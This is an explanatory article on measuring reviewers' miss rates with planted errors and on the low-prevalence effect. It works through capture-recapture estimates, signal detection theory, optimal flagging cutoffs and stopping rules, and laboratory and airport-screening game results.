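# The low-prevalence effect and miss rates measured with planted errors

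## How planted errors measure what reviewers miss

Error seeding is a way to measure a reviewer's miss rate, which is the share of flawed items that the reviewer passes as clean. Suppose a team has people check written answers before they go out and wants to know this rate. The team's records list only the flaws that reviewers caught, so it doesn't know the total number of flawed answers and can't calculate the share missed. Instead, the team can put known errors into the answers without telling the reviewers where, and count how many they catch.

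Planting errors has the awkward side effect of making errors more common. People miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Prevalence is the share of items that contain a target, and a target is whatever the searcher has to find, such as a weapon in a bag, a tumour on a scan or a wrong figure in a report. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, cite laboratory searches in which miss rates rose from 10% to 30–40% or more when experimenters lowered the prevalence and changed nothing else.

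### From caught errors to total errors

Radar crews on long watches were already being shown artificial aircraft, partly to keep them alert and partly to score them. Programmers took up the idea around 1970, planting bugs in software. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force by the Polytechnic Institute of New York, credits H. D. Mills with the suggestion and compares it to a wildlife census, in which biologists catch some fish, tag them, put them back, and count how many tags turn up in the next catch. The planted bugs correspond to the tagged fish.

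The estimate is short:

N = n / (1 − m)

The estimated number of real errors in the whole batch is N = n / (1 − m), where n is the number of real errors the reviewer found and m is the miss rate on the planted ones. The formula holds if the reviewer catches the same share, 1 − m, of real and planted errors, because then n = (1 − m)N.

In an example from the 1977 report, someone plants 20 bugs in a program, and a debugger who doesn't know which they are finds 25 bugs, 6 of them planted. The debugger has missed 14 of the 20 planted bugs, so m is 0.70. The other 19 bugs found are real, so the estimated number of real bugs is 19 / 0.30, or about 63. The program actually had 80. With only 20 planted bugs, finding one more or one fewer of them changes the estimate a lot. If 5 of the 25 bugs found had been planted, the estimate would have been exactly 80, and if 4 had been, it would have been 105.

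This method assumes that planted and real errors are equally hard to find. The report concedes that this "may not reflect the facts of life in computerland", where some bugs are easy for anyone to find and others are hard for everyone. Yip (1995), in *Estimating the Number of Errors In a System Using a Martingale Approach*, derived an estimator that drops the assumption and allows real errors to be found faster or slower than planted ones. The user must know the ratio between the two rates beforehand, because it can't be estimated from the audit data alone. If the debugger above finds real bugs only half as often as planted ones, the 19 real bugs found imply a total of 19 / 0.15, or about 127, twice the first estimate.

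Estimates of the number of real errors can vary widely even when they use the correct ratio for how easily real and planted errors are found. Yip simulated a system with 400 real errors and 50 planted ones, with the real errors half as easy to find. The simpler of two estimators averaged about 402 whether testing stopped after 30% or 90% of the planted errors had been found, but its standard deviation was about 104 at 30% and 50 at 90%.

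### Planting raises prevalence

For example, a team might have 1,000 answers, 10 of which have a real flaw. The natural prevalence, before the team plants any flaws, is 1%. The team then picks 100 of the 990 clean answers and plants one flaw in each. The batch now has 110 flawed answers, so prevalence has risen from 1% to 11%.

People tend to miss a larger share of flaws when 1% of items are flawed than when 11% are. The miss rate the team measures on the seeded batch is therefore probably lower than its miss rate in ordinary work.

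Prevalence doesn't bias the estimate N for the seeded batch, because the reviewer met the real and the planted flaws at the same 11%. Suppose the reviewer catches 80 of the 100 planted flaws and 8 of the 10 real ones. Then m is 0.20 and N is 8 / 0.80 = 10, which is correct. The bias appears when the team applies the 20% miss rate to next month's answers, where flaws occur at their natural prevalence. Correcting for that requires a model of how a reviewer decides to flag something, usually signal detection theory.

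### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory deals with yes/no judgements under uncertainty. NYU's *Signal Detection Theory*, a set of lecture notes, introduces it with a radiologist looking for a tumour on a CT scan. The tumour is there or it isn't, and the doctor says yes or no, which makes four possible outcomes. For the 1,000 answers above, and a reviewer who also flags about 5% of the clean ones, they look like this:

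| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed answer (110) | Hit: 88 | Miss: 22 |
| Clean answer (890) | False alarm: 45 | Correct rejection: 845 |

The hit rate H is the share of flawed items that the reviewer flags, here 88 / 110 or 0.80. The miss rate is 1 − H. The false alarm rate F is the share of clean items that the reviewer flags, here 45 / 890 or about 0.05. Neither rate means much without the other, because a reviewer who flags everything has a miss rate of zero.

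Planted flaws only measure H. To measure false alarms, someone has to judge which flags on unplanted items are correct. The formula for N also needs that check, since n should include only real errors. *To Err Is Human* (2025), a test of an AI system that looks for mistakes in published AI papers, used a separate test for each purpose. The researchers planted 90 mistakes in 15 papers to see what share the checker caught. They also had people judge all 316 possible mistakes it had flagged in 60 published papers. This second test gives the share of flags that are correct, which is useful but isn't F, because the denominator is flags rather than clean items. That share also drops when real errors get rarer, even if the checker behaves exactly as before.

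Ranking reviewers by how many planted errors they catch can mislead if false alarms aren't counted. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. But the best system also made 512 comments, compared with 125 from the worst, and Litvak did not check how many of the comments were correct. Some of the gap could therefore come from a greater willingness to criticize rather than from skill.

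Signal detection theory separates the two. In the version that Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out, every item leaves the judge with an impression of some strength, for a reviewer something like "how wrong does this look?". Clean items vary in how wrong they look, and their impressions form a bell curve. Flawed items form a second bell curve of the same width, further up the scale, and the two overlap. The reviewer flags whatever lands above some cutoff. Two numbers then describe the reviewer:

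d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z gives the point on a standard bell curve that has a given share of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the area lies to the left of the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. z(0.80) is 0.84 because 80% of the area lies to the left of a point 0.84 standard deviations above the middle, and z(0.05) is −1.64 because 5% lies to the left of a point 1.64 standard deviations below it.

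For the reviewer in the table, d' is 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.49 (calculated before rounding). This is the reviewer's sensitivity, and it means that the average flawed answer looks wrong by about two and a half standard deviations more than the average clean one. The criterion c is −(0.84 − 1.64) / 2, or about 0.40, and measures how far the cutoff is from the midpoint between the two curves. A positive value means that the reviewer needs more evidence than the midpoint before flagging an answer, and a negative value means that the reviewer needs less. Stanislaw and Todorov's example is a judge who flags much more readily, with H at 0.93, F at 0.31, d' at 2.00 and c at −0.50.

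If d' stays at 2.49 and c rises to 0.90, the hit rate drops to about 0.63 and the false alarm rate to about 0.016. The reviewer can tell good answers from bad as well as before but now misses 37% of the bad ones instead of 20%. Low prevalence seems to act mostly by raising the criterion, c. Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a search with rare targets and one with targets on about half the trials. Rarity raised the criterion by 1.80 standard deviations on average, a very large effect, while the average change in d' was 0.13 and not reliably different from zero. Small studies tended to report the biggest criterion shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the 1.80.

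The formulas assume that both bell curves are normal and equally wide, and Stanislaw and Todorov call the assumption of equal widths "particularly suspect". If the widths differ, d' changes even when only the cutoff has moved. This problem can't be detected from plain yes/no data, but it can be from graded confidence ratings. In a small audit, a reviewer may also catch every planted flaw, say 20 of 20, which gives a hit rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite. One fix is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and of false alarms, and 1 to the number of flawed and of clean items, before dividing. The hit rate is then 20.5 / 21, about 0.98, which has a finite z.

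### Tired reviewers and easy plants

Reviewers also miss more errors as a long session goes on. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement* (Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a robust finding in continuous monitoring. It depends on time at the task, whereas the low-prevalence effect depends on how often targets appear, so a fresh reviewer can show the low-prevalence effect without the vigilance decrement. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items late in a shift, usually because they have become more reluctant to flag items and not because they see less well. That reluctance means a higher c, which low prevalence can also produce, so a team can't use c alone to distinguish the two effects.

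An experiment can separate the effect of rarity from that of drowsiness by keeping the session length and total number of targets constant. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, Chan and Chan (2022) had students monitor 24 bars that kept changing colour and rotating, and press one key for a green bar and another for a vertical one. Each 15-minute session had 70 targets, 60 of one type and 10 of the other, so any drowsiness should have affected both types alike. The students still missed each type more often in the session where it was rare. In a further experiment, where whole sessions had either many or few targets, Chan and Chan measured alertness separately with a flash-detection task and found no difference between the two kinds of session.

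*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) complicates this a little. In the study, 60 people looked for a T among Ls, with a T on either 10% or 50% of trials. A quarter of the trials were followed by a question about whether their thoughts had been elsewhere. Once the statistical models included mind wandering, prevalence added little to the explanation of misses. The researchers think that rare targets make minds wander, which leads to misses, and that rarity also has some direct effect. If they are right, lapses of attention are part of how the low-prevalence effect works, and a team can't treat them as an entirely separate problem. The Chan and Chan result is still evidence that general drowsiness doesn't fully explain the effect.

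The miss rate measured with planted flaws depends on how hard they are to spot as well as how common they are. If they are easier to spot than real flaws, the measured miss rate will be too low at any prevalence. The low-prevalence effect also makes it too low when flaws are more common in the test than in real work, so a reassuringly low figure may be wrong for both reasons. To separate the two effects, a team can plant the same kinds of flaw at two seeding rates (the share of items that get a planted flaw). If the reviewers are equally fresh both times, a change in the miss rate points to prevalence. The team can measure the effect of difficulty by keeping the seeding rate fixed and changing how obvious the flaws are.

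Reviewers can catch far fewer planted errors when the errors are subtle. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test with 177 planted errors in astrophysics papers and 180 in machine learning papers, graded from subtle to blatant. Almost every system's average detection rate rose as the errors became more blatant. Three of the better systems caught between 57% and 73% of the subtlest errors. A miss rate from such a test therefore depends on both the reviewer and whoever wrote the errors.

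Litvak's first planted errors were so basic that the AI models caught nearly all of them. It took several rounds to make the benchmark hard, largely by deleting text from the papers instead of inserting mistakes. All seven errors that no system caught were deletions. Litvak also considers applying the seeding formula separately to each error type. If reviewers catch only 10% of the planted errors of one type, the formula estimates that there are ten times as many real errors of that type as they found. For a type that nobody catches, the catch rate, 1 − m, is zero, so the formula gives no estimate.

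## What theory predicts when errors are rare

A reviewer can miss a larger share of errors when they are rare without being careless. A reviewer who wants to make as few wrong calls as possible should miss more of them, and so should one who wants to save time, even after counting the time that missed errors take up later. Each goal leads to a formula for how much the miss rate should rise. In Wolfe and Van Wert's 2010 account of how people actually search, rare targets lead searchers to demand more evidence before calling something a target and to give up sooner.

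### The best cutoff for flagging

Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, give the criterion c, or cutoff for flagging, that produces the most correct calls:

c = ln((1 − p) / p) / d'

Here p is the prevalence, ln is the natural logarithm and d' is the reviewer's sensitivity.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule. To be right as often as possible, a reviewer should flag an item whenever it is more likely to be flawed than clean, given how wrong it looks. At 1% prevalence there are 99 clean items for every flawed one, so an impression has to be 99 times as common among flawed items as among clean ones before the item is equally likely to be either. At 50% prevalence a ratio of 1 is enough. If the two bell curves are equally wide, this ratio is e^(d'x) for an impression that lies x standard deviations above the midpoint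 between them. Setting e^(d'c) equal to (1 − p) / p and taking logarithms gives the formula.

With d' = 2, an ideal observer (a reviewer who always uses the best cutoff) would get these results:

| Prevalence | Best c | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Miss rate if a miss is 10 times as costly as a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 16% | 16% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 1.10 | 54% | 1.8% | 15% |
| 1% | 2.30 | 90% | 0.05% | 56% |

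Missing 90% of the flaws minimises the total number of wrong calls. Suppose this reviewer checks 10,000 answers, 100 of them flawed. With the cutoff at the midpoint, the reviewer misses about 16 flaws and flags about 1,570 clean answers, for a total of nearly 1,590 wrong calls. With the best cutoff, the reviewer misses 90 flaws but flags only about 5 clean answers, for a total of 95. Passing every answer unread would produce 100 wrong calls, so a reviewer who counts all mistakes equally gains almost nothing by reviewing at this prevalence.

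Usually a miss is worse than a false alarm. If it costs K times as much, the best cutoff becomes:

c = (ln((1 − p) / p) − ln K) / d'

At 1% prevalence, a K of 99 exactly offsets the rarity of flaws and returns the cutoff to the midpoint. The reviewer then misses only 16% of the flaws but raises about 19 false alarms for every flaw caught.

Higher stakes don't remove the low-prevalence effect, though. The ln K term is the same at every prevalence, so a drop from 10% to 1% raises the best cutoff by 1.2 when d' is 2, however serious a miss is. In the last column of the table, that drop still raises the miss rate from 15% to 56%.

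The best cutoff also moves further when errors are hard to spot, because d' is in the denominator. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, lowering the prevalence from 50% to 10% raises the ideal observer's miss rate from 7% to 22% when d' is 3, but from 31% to 96% when d' is 1. When errors are rare, a reviewer who can barely tell good answers from bad does best by relying mostly on the prevalence and passing nearly everything.

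Maniscalco and colleagues stress that a strategy is optimal only for a particular goal. A 90% miss rate is best for someone who wants the fewest wrong calls, but it could be terrible for a hospital. A reviewer and an employer may also weigh misses and false alarms differently. If colleagues complain about every false alarm and nobody traces misses back to the reviewer, a high cutoff is rational for the reviewer even if the employer wants a low one.

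Some evidence suggests that people take both prevalence and payoffs into account. In *Homo economicus in visual search*, Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona (2009) had people look for a familiar object in cluttered scenes, and varied how often it was present and what people earned or lost. People found a smaller share of the objects when these were rarer, and their choices maximised their expected reward. The finding that they maximised reward depends on correcting for how people perceive rewards, because perceived reward isn't proportional to the actual amount. Earlier studies left the correction out and found that people fell short of the optimum.

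### The best time to stop checking

The criterion formula assumes that the reviewer has already examined the whole item. Someone checking a long report also has to decide when to stop reading. *Towards an optimal decision strategy of visual search* (2014) gives its ideal searcher a stopping rule that minimises the sum of two terms: the error rate, and the average search time multiplied by a weight for how much time matters. The best balance between speed and accuracy depends on the situation. For example, an animal should search faster when it is competing for prey than when it might eat a poisonous mushroom.

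Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out a stopping rule for people who check drafts written by AI. It uses a law of detection from *Search and Screening*, a 1946 report for the US Navy by B. O. Koopman. If someone searches steadily, with no better idea of where the target is, the chance of not having found it yet shrinks exponentially. The chance of finding an error within V minutes, if there is one, is then:

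s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/k)

The constant k is the mean time to find an error. If k is 5 minutes, the reviewer has a 63% chance of finding the error within 5 minutes, 86% within 10 and 95% within 15.

Suppose a share q of drafts have an error, so q is the prevalence. Repairing an error costs R minutes, and missing it costs D minutes later on, where D is larger than R. Checking every draft for V minutes then has an expected cost per draft of:

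V + q × (s(V) × R + (1 − s(V)) × D)

Another minute of checking is worthwhile if it saves more than a minute on average. After V minutes, the chance that a draft has an error that the reviewer still hasn't found is q × e^(−V/k). Checking then finds such errors at a rate of 1/k per minute, and each find saves D − R minutes. The reviewer should stop when the expected saving has fallen to one minute per minute of checking:

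q × e^(−V/k) × (D − R) / k = 1

Lijo defines a break-even error rate, here called q0, as k / (D − R). Solving for V gives the best checking time:

V* = k ln(q / q0)

The miss rate on flawed drafts is the chance that an error is still unfound after V* minutes, which is e^(−V*/k). Substituting V* gives:

miss rate = q0 / q

If q is below q0, checking takes more time than it saves on average, and the best choice is to pass every draft unread. In Lijo's example, k is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and D is 600 minutes (ten hours), so q0 is about 0.85%.

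| Share of drafts with an error | Best checking time per draft | Miss rate on flawed drafts | Share of all drafts that go out with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20.4 minutes | 1.7% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 8.5% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 85% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 100% | 0.5% |

When one draft in a hundred has an error, the reviewer misses 85% of the errors, even though each miss wastes ten hours. Because errors are this rare, checking at first saves only about 1.2 minutes per minute spent, and after 50 seconds any further checking takes more time than it saves. Each tenfold drop in the error rate shortens the best checking time by the same 2.3k minutes, here about 11.5 minutes, until the rate gets close to q0.

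The last column is constant for starting chances of error down to q0, because the reviewer always stops when the chance of an unfound error in the draft has fallen to q0. Drafts that start with a higher chance of error take longer to review. Lijo concludes that a better AI model makes the work faster but doesn't reduce the errors left in it, until the model is good enough that people should stop checking.

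These miss rates aren't directly comparable with those of the ideal observer in the previous table. Both models give a miss rate near 90% at 1% prevalence, but this is a coincidence of the numbers chosen. At 10% prevalence, one gives 54% and the other 8.5%. The models also miss errors for different reasons. The ideal observer examines every item and lets through errors that don't look wrong enough, whereas Lijo's reviewer would recognise any error on sight but stops before reaching some of them.

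### When the stopping formula fails

Lijo's formula assumes that each draft has at most one error that matters, that repairs always work, and that there are no false alarms. It also assumes that the reviewer knows the true error rate, minimises expected time, including the time later lost to misses, and spends the full V* minutes on every draft even after finding an error.

The exact results depend heavily on Koopman's law. Lijo also tried detection curves in which errors become harder or easier to find the longer someone looks. With those curves, checking time no longer followed the logarithm of the error rate, and the share of drafts that went out with an error was no longer constant. But with any detection curve, a reviewer who expects fewer errors never has a reason to check for longer.

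Koopman's law also implies that a search never runs out of places to look, but a short document has a limited number of things to check. In Lijo's own test, an AI reviewer could look up all nine figures in a brief, and when it did, it caught every planted error. For an item like that, a reviewer who checks everything has a miss rate of zero at any prevalence, and the low-prevalence effect can appear only when the reviewer skips parts.

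Stopping at the first error makes much less difference. It lowers the miss rate from 8.5% to 7.7% at 10% prevalence and leaves it at about 85% at 1% prevalence.

A wrong belief about the error rate can matter far more. Reviewers decide how long to check based on the rate they expect, so someone who thinks 1% of drafts are flawed when the true rate is 10% checks for 0.8 minutes and misses 85% of the errors instead of 8.5%. By Lijo's calculation, this adds 33.5 minutes per draft once someone has dealt with the extra misses. Overestimating the rate tenfold adds only about 7 minutes. In an audit with planted flaws, the seeding rate therefore affects checking time only if it changes how many errors reviewers expect.

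Making errors quicker to find shortens the best checking time when errors are common but lengthens it when they are rare. If k drops from 5 minutes to 2.5, for example because every figure comes with a link to its source, q0 halves to 0.42%. At an error rate of 10%, the best checking time falls from 12.3 to 7.9 minutes. At 1%, it rises from 0.8 to 2.1 minutes because checking is now more worthwhile, and the miss rate halves to 42%.

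People seem to adjust their searching to how quickly they usually find things. In *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, researchers secretly inserted targets into displays during the search to control how soon people could find one. When targets appeared after about two seconds, people gave up on displays without a target over three seconds (25%) sooner than in a control experiment. Lijo's model also predicts this, provided that target prevalence is well above q0.

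### Two thresholds

Wolfe and Van Wert's account combines a cutoff with a stopping rule. Caruso and colleagues call it a leading account of how prevalence changes visual search. It treats a search as a series of small decisions. The searcher looks at one object, decides whether it is the target, and moves on to the next if it isn't. Two thresholds control this process:

- The identification threshold is how much evidence the searcher needs before calling an object a target. It works like the criterion c, but applies to each object separately.
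- The quitting threshold is how much searching the person does before declaring the whole item clean.

When targets become rare, the identification threshold rises and the quitting threshold falls. Both changes cause misses. A search error is a miss in which the person never looked at the target, and an identification error is one in which they looked at it but didn't recognise it. If a is the chance of reaching the target before quitting and h is the chance of recognising it once there, then:

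miss rate = 1 − a × h

For example, a reviewer might check 19 of the 20 figures in a report and recognise 90% of the wrong figures among them. If one figure is wrong, the miss rate is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5%. If the reviewer starts quitting after 10 figures but still recognises 90% of the wrong ones among those checked, the miss rate rises to 55%.

The standard formulas for d' and c can't separate the two thresholds, because they treat the whole report as a single judgement. Suppose the reviewer also wrongly flags 0.5% of the correct figures. Checking 19 figures in a clean report gives a false alarm rate of about 9%, and checking 10 gives about 5%. Early quitting alone would then raise the measured c from 0.14 to 0.89 and lower the measured d' from 2.4 to 1.5, even though the reviewer's ability to spot errors and the evidence demanded per figure haven't changed. Across the studies that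 Caruso and colleagues pooled, d' hardly changed with prevalence. This suggests that early quitting on this scale isn't usually the main cause of the low-prevalence effect, although averaging over many kinds of search could hide some where it is.

Wolfe and Van Wert based the account partly on response times. The paper's abstract, which Schneier reprinted in *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010), reports that the time people took to declare a display clean rose and fell with prevalence, while the time they took to report a target didn't. A single criterion for the whole display can't explain this, because it determines only what the searcher answers, not when.

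People may stop searching early even when there is very little to search. *Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance* discusses tasks that people can do in a single glance, and attributes some results to people quitting before they found the target when there were many distracting objects. It adds that the decision to stop depends largely on how likely people think a target is.

Other changes could add to the misses. *No stone unturned* reports that when people search by handling objects, they also spend less time examining each one if targets are rare. A hurried look could make a target harder to recognise, which would lower h even if searchers demanded no more evidence than before. For searches of moving or changing displays, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* proposes a different threshold, which is how much an object has to resemble the target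 before the searcher looks at it. Raising that threshold would also make searches shorter, because searchers would look at fewer objects.

### False alarms and time on clean items

All three accounts predict more misses when errors are rare, so a higher miss rate can't show which is right. They differ more on what should happen to clean items:

| Account | False alarm rate when errors become rarer | Time spent on clean items |
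|---|---|---|
| Best criterion | Falls, from 16% to 0.05% in the example with d' = 2 | No prediction |
| Best stopping time | No prediction, because the model has no false alarms | Falls by 2.3k minutes for each tenfold drop in the error rate, and is zero below q0 |
| Two thresholds | Falls | Falls |

The two-threshold account predicts the direction of each effect but not its size, because it doesn't specify how far each threshold moves. It also predicts that reviewers should speed up more on clean items than on flawed ones, since finding an error ends the search before the reviewer reaches the quitting threshold. In the basic version of Lijo's model, the reviewer spends the same time checking clean and flawed items.

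It is therefore useful to record checking time in an audit. If the miss rate rises while the time on clean items stays the same, the reviewers have probably started demanding more evidence before they flag an error. If the time falls, they may be quitting early or looking at each part more briefly. False alarms are less informative, because a reviewer who reads less of each item also has fewer chances to flag something by mistake.

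False alarms don't always fall as predicted. In Chan and Chan's sessions with constantly changing bars, people missed more of the targets when they were rare, but their false alarm rate didn't depend on how common the targets were. This counts against a pure criterion shift. However, people made only one to six false alarms per session on average, and Chan and Chan think some may have been slips of the finger, so a small real change would have been hard to see.

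## How large the effect is in laboratory search

In two experiments, people missed 6% or 7% of targets when they appeared in half of the trials, and about 30% when they appeared in 1% or 2% of trials. The size of the effect varies a lot between tasks, and there is much less evidence on targets rarer than 1%. Many real searches are for targets that rare. For example, *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cases of breast cancer per 1,000 women screened in North America.

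### Looking for tools in a bag

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, gave people an artificial version of airport baggage screening. Each display held a jumble of everyday objects, and people had to decide whether one of them was a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when 50% of displays had one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

People who search at 1% prevalence also get less practice at recognising tools, which could have explained the extra misses. To check this, the researchers compared stretches of searching with similar numbers of tools. People missed 41% of the roughly 40 tools in 4,000 trials at 1% prevalence, but only 11% of the roughly 34 tools in the first 100 trials at 34%. So lack of practice can't explain most of the gap. Tiredness might explain some of it, since 4,000 trials take far longer than 100. But Chan and Chan still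 found an effect of rarity when sessions were equally long and had the same total number of targets.

Miyazaki (2015), in *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, ran a close repeat of the task and analysed the results of 97 students. Each display had six objects, and the possible targets were a hammer, saw, plier, axe, drill and wrench. The students read a message about the prevalence before each block and saw "Correct" or "Wrong" after each answer. They did 500 trials at 2% prevalence, 100 at 10% and 100 at 50%, once with cameras filming them and once without. Without the cameras, they got these results:

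| Prevalence | Miss rate | False alarm rate | d' | c | Best c for the fewest wrong calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.3% | 2.7% | 3.63 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 10% | 19.0% | 0.4% | 3.40 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| 2% | 33.4% | 0.1% | 3.45 | 1.24 | 1.13 |

The last column gives the best criterion, calculated from the measured d' with Maniscalco and colleagues' formula. The students' criterion rose by about as much as the best value did, and was slightly stricter than it at every prevalence. The match is approximate. At 2% and 10% prevalence, the average student made less than one false alarm, so c depends partly on how Miyazaki adjusted scores of zero.

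The stricter criterion reduced the total number of mistakes. At these rates, the students would make about seven misses and one false alarm in 1,000 displays at 2% prevalence. If they had kept their miss and false alarm rates from the 50% condition, they would have made about one miss but 27 false alarms.

Filming affected miss rates much less than prevalence did. The students had heard that a stranger would analyse the recordings, and at 2% prevalence they missed 30.7% of the tools with filming and 33.4% without it. The reduction across all three prevalences was barely statistically significant, and the low-prevalence effect was about as large with filming as without it.

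In both experiments, the increase in the miss rate depended more on the ratio between two prevalences than on the difference between them. In Miyazaki's experiment, the drops in prevalence from 50% to 10% and from 10% to 2% were both fivefold. The first raised the miss rate by 13 percentage points and the second by 14, although the first was a drop of 40 points and the second a drop of 8. In the 2005 experiment, a fivefold drop raised the miss rate by 9 points and a tenfold drop raised it by 14.

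Researchers have since found the effect in many other kinds of search. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists searches for letters, driving hazards, moving objects, mammogram abnormalities and skin lesions. The effect occurs even in an easy search, such as finding a horizontal line among vertical ones. Miss rates can be higher than in the tool search. Untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets at a prevalence of 10% or below, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

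### Targets rarer than one in a hundred

Laboratories seldom study very rare targets because it takes too many trials. At 0.1% prevalence, a person has to search about 20,000 displays to encounter 20 targets. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, avoided this problem by analysing millions of trials from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for forbidden objects in simulated X-rays of luggage.

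The game had 78 kinds of illegal item, from water bottles and scissors to guns and dynamite. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of them each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players missed these 73% of the time, compared with 8% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

The detection rate fell roughly with the logarithm of an item's frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered the detection rate by about the same number of percentage points. The fit was close, with an adjusted R² of 0.92, where 1 would be perfect. Quartz's *How psychologists used a mobile game to make airport baggage screening better* describes an analysis of later data from the same game, covering more than 2 billion plays on over 7 million devices, in which players were again much more likely to miss particularly rare targets.

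These percentages are the frequencies of single kinds of item, so they aren't comparable with the prevalences in the tool experiments. A player who seldom saw dynamite could still be finding water bottles and scissors regularly. The game therefore shows how people miss a rare kind of target while finding common kinds, a situation Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner also tested in a separate experiment. It can't show how many targets people would miss if nearly every bag were clean.

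The cause of the misses is also less certain in the game than in a laboratory experiment, where an experimenter can make the same object, such as a hammer, common for one group and rare for another. In the game, the rare and common items were different objects. If the rare ones were also harder to recognise, that explains some of the gap between 8% and 73%. Players also had less practice with the rare items. The 2005 control makes it unlikely that practice explains the whole gap, but it doesn't show how much practice mattered in the game.

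The players were members of the public on their phones, and no real passengers were at risk. Smithsonian Magazine notes that Mitroff and Biggs didn't test professional screeners. The hit rates are therefore weak evidence of how many guns get past airport security, but better evidence that miss rates keep rising as prevalence falls well below 1%, a range that few laboratory experiments reach.

### Pooling the experiments

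Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a low prevalence of 1–30% and a medium one of 40–60%. They expressed the changes as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation between people, with a small correction for sample size.

| | Average g | 95% interval for the average | 95% range for a new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion (c) | −1.80 | −2.14 to −1.46 | −3.50 to −0.10 |
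| Sensitivity (d') | 0.13 | −0.11 to 0.37 | −0.66 to 0.92 |

The figures are medium prevalence minus low prevalence, so the negative g for the criterion means that people demanded more evidence when targets were rare. The ranges in the last column are much wider than those in the column before it because the true effect seems to differ between experiments. A new study could find almost no shift in the criterion, or one nearly twice the average.

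Some individual experiments may still find a real change in sensitivity. Miyazaki's students, for example, had a slightly lower d' at 2% prevalence than at 50%, and the difference was statistically significant. The signal detection model predicts that misses should rise by 26 percentage points. The lower d' accounts for only about 3 of those points, and the higher criterion accounts for the rest.

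### From standard deviations to missed targets

The effect on the criterion (g = 1.80) is very large compared with ordinary differences between people. If criteria follow a bell curve with the same spread in both conditions, the average person looking for rare targets has a stricter criterion than about 96% of people looking for common ones.

The pooled g of 1.80 measures the rise in c relative to the spread of scores between people, whereas the unit of c is the spread of impressions within one person's judgements. A g of 1.80 therefore doesn't mean that c rises by 1.80, or that misses rise by any particular number of percentage points. In Miyazaki's data, c rose by 1.05 as prevalence fell from 50% to 2%. The published standard errors imply that the students' criteria had a standard deviation of only about 0.25, so this rise corresponds to a g of roughly 4, more than twice the pooled average.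 Yet misses rose by 27 points, not much more than the 23 points in the 2005 experiment. The g was large mainly because the students' criteria were so similar.

To convert a criterion shift into misses, a team needs c and d' in their original units:

miss rate = Φ(c − d'/2)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies to the left of x. The formula follows because the average flawed item lies d'/2 above the midpoint between the two curves, the cutoff lies c above that midpoint, and the reviewer misses every flawed item below the cutoff.

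In the examples below, c starts at 0 and g is always 1.80 in size.

| d' | Standard deviation of c between people | Rise in c | Miss rate before | Miss rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 7% | 15% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 1.08 | 7% | 34% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 16% | 29% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 2% | 6% |

The same effect size (g) can correspond to a rise in misses of 4 percentage points or 27. The pooled result is good evidence that rarity makes people stricter about reporting a target, but a team can't use it to predict how many more errors its own reviewers will miss.

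### What makes the shift larger or smaller

Caruso and colleagues ran 24 tests of features that might change the effect, 12 on the criterion and 12 on sensitivity. Only two were significant, both for the criterion. At the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce about one significant result in every 20 tests, so neither finding is secure on its own, although the researchers had predicted both.

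The criterion shift was 0.97 larger (95% interval 0.08 to 1.86) when people learned after every trial whether they were right than when they got no feedback. Most feedback in a low-prevalence search confirms that there was no target, which may teach people to expect none. Caruso and colleagues warn that laboratory studies with constant feedback may therefore overstate the effect for jobs where people seldom learn whether they were right. Individual experiments without feedback have had mixed results. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found no reliable rise in misses, but Dewis and colleagues found one.

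Feedback summaries given after a whole block of trials made no reliable difference, but all six estimates came from one publication, so this kind of feedback remains largely untested.

The criterion shift also depended significantly on the gap in prevalence between the two conditions, growing by 0.054 with each extra percentage point. With a 50% baseline, the model therefore predicts a shift about 0.43 larger at 2% prevalence than at 10%. The slope didn't depend reliably on whether people got feedback.

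The size of the shift didn't differ reliably between professional searchers (radiologists and security officers) and novices, or between searches with and without time limits. It also didn't depend reliably on whether people searched medical images, simulated baggage, objects or letters. Real differences could still exist but be too small for the available studies to detect, especially when their results vary this much.

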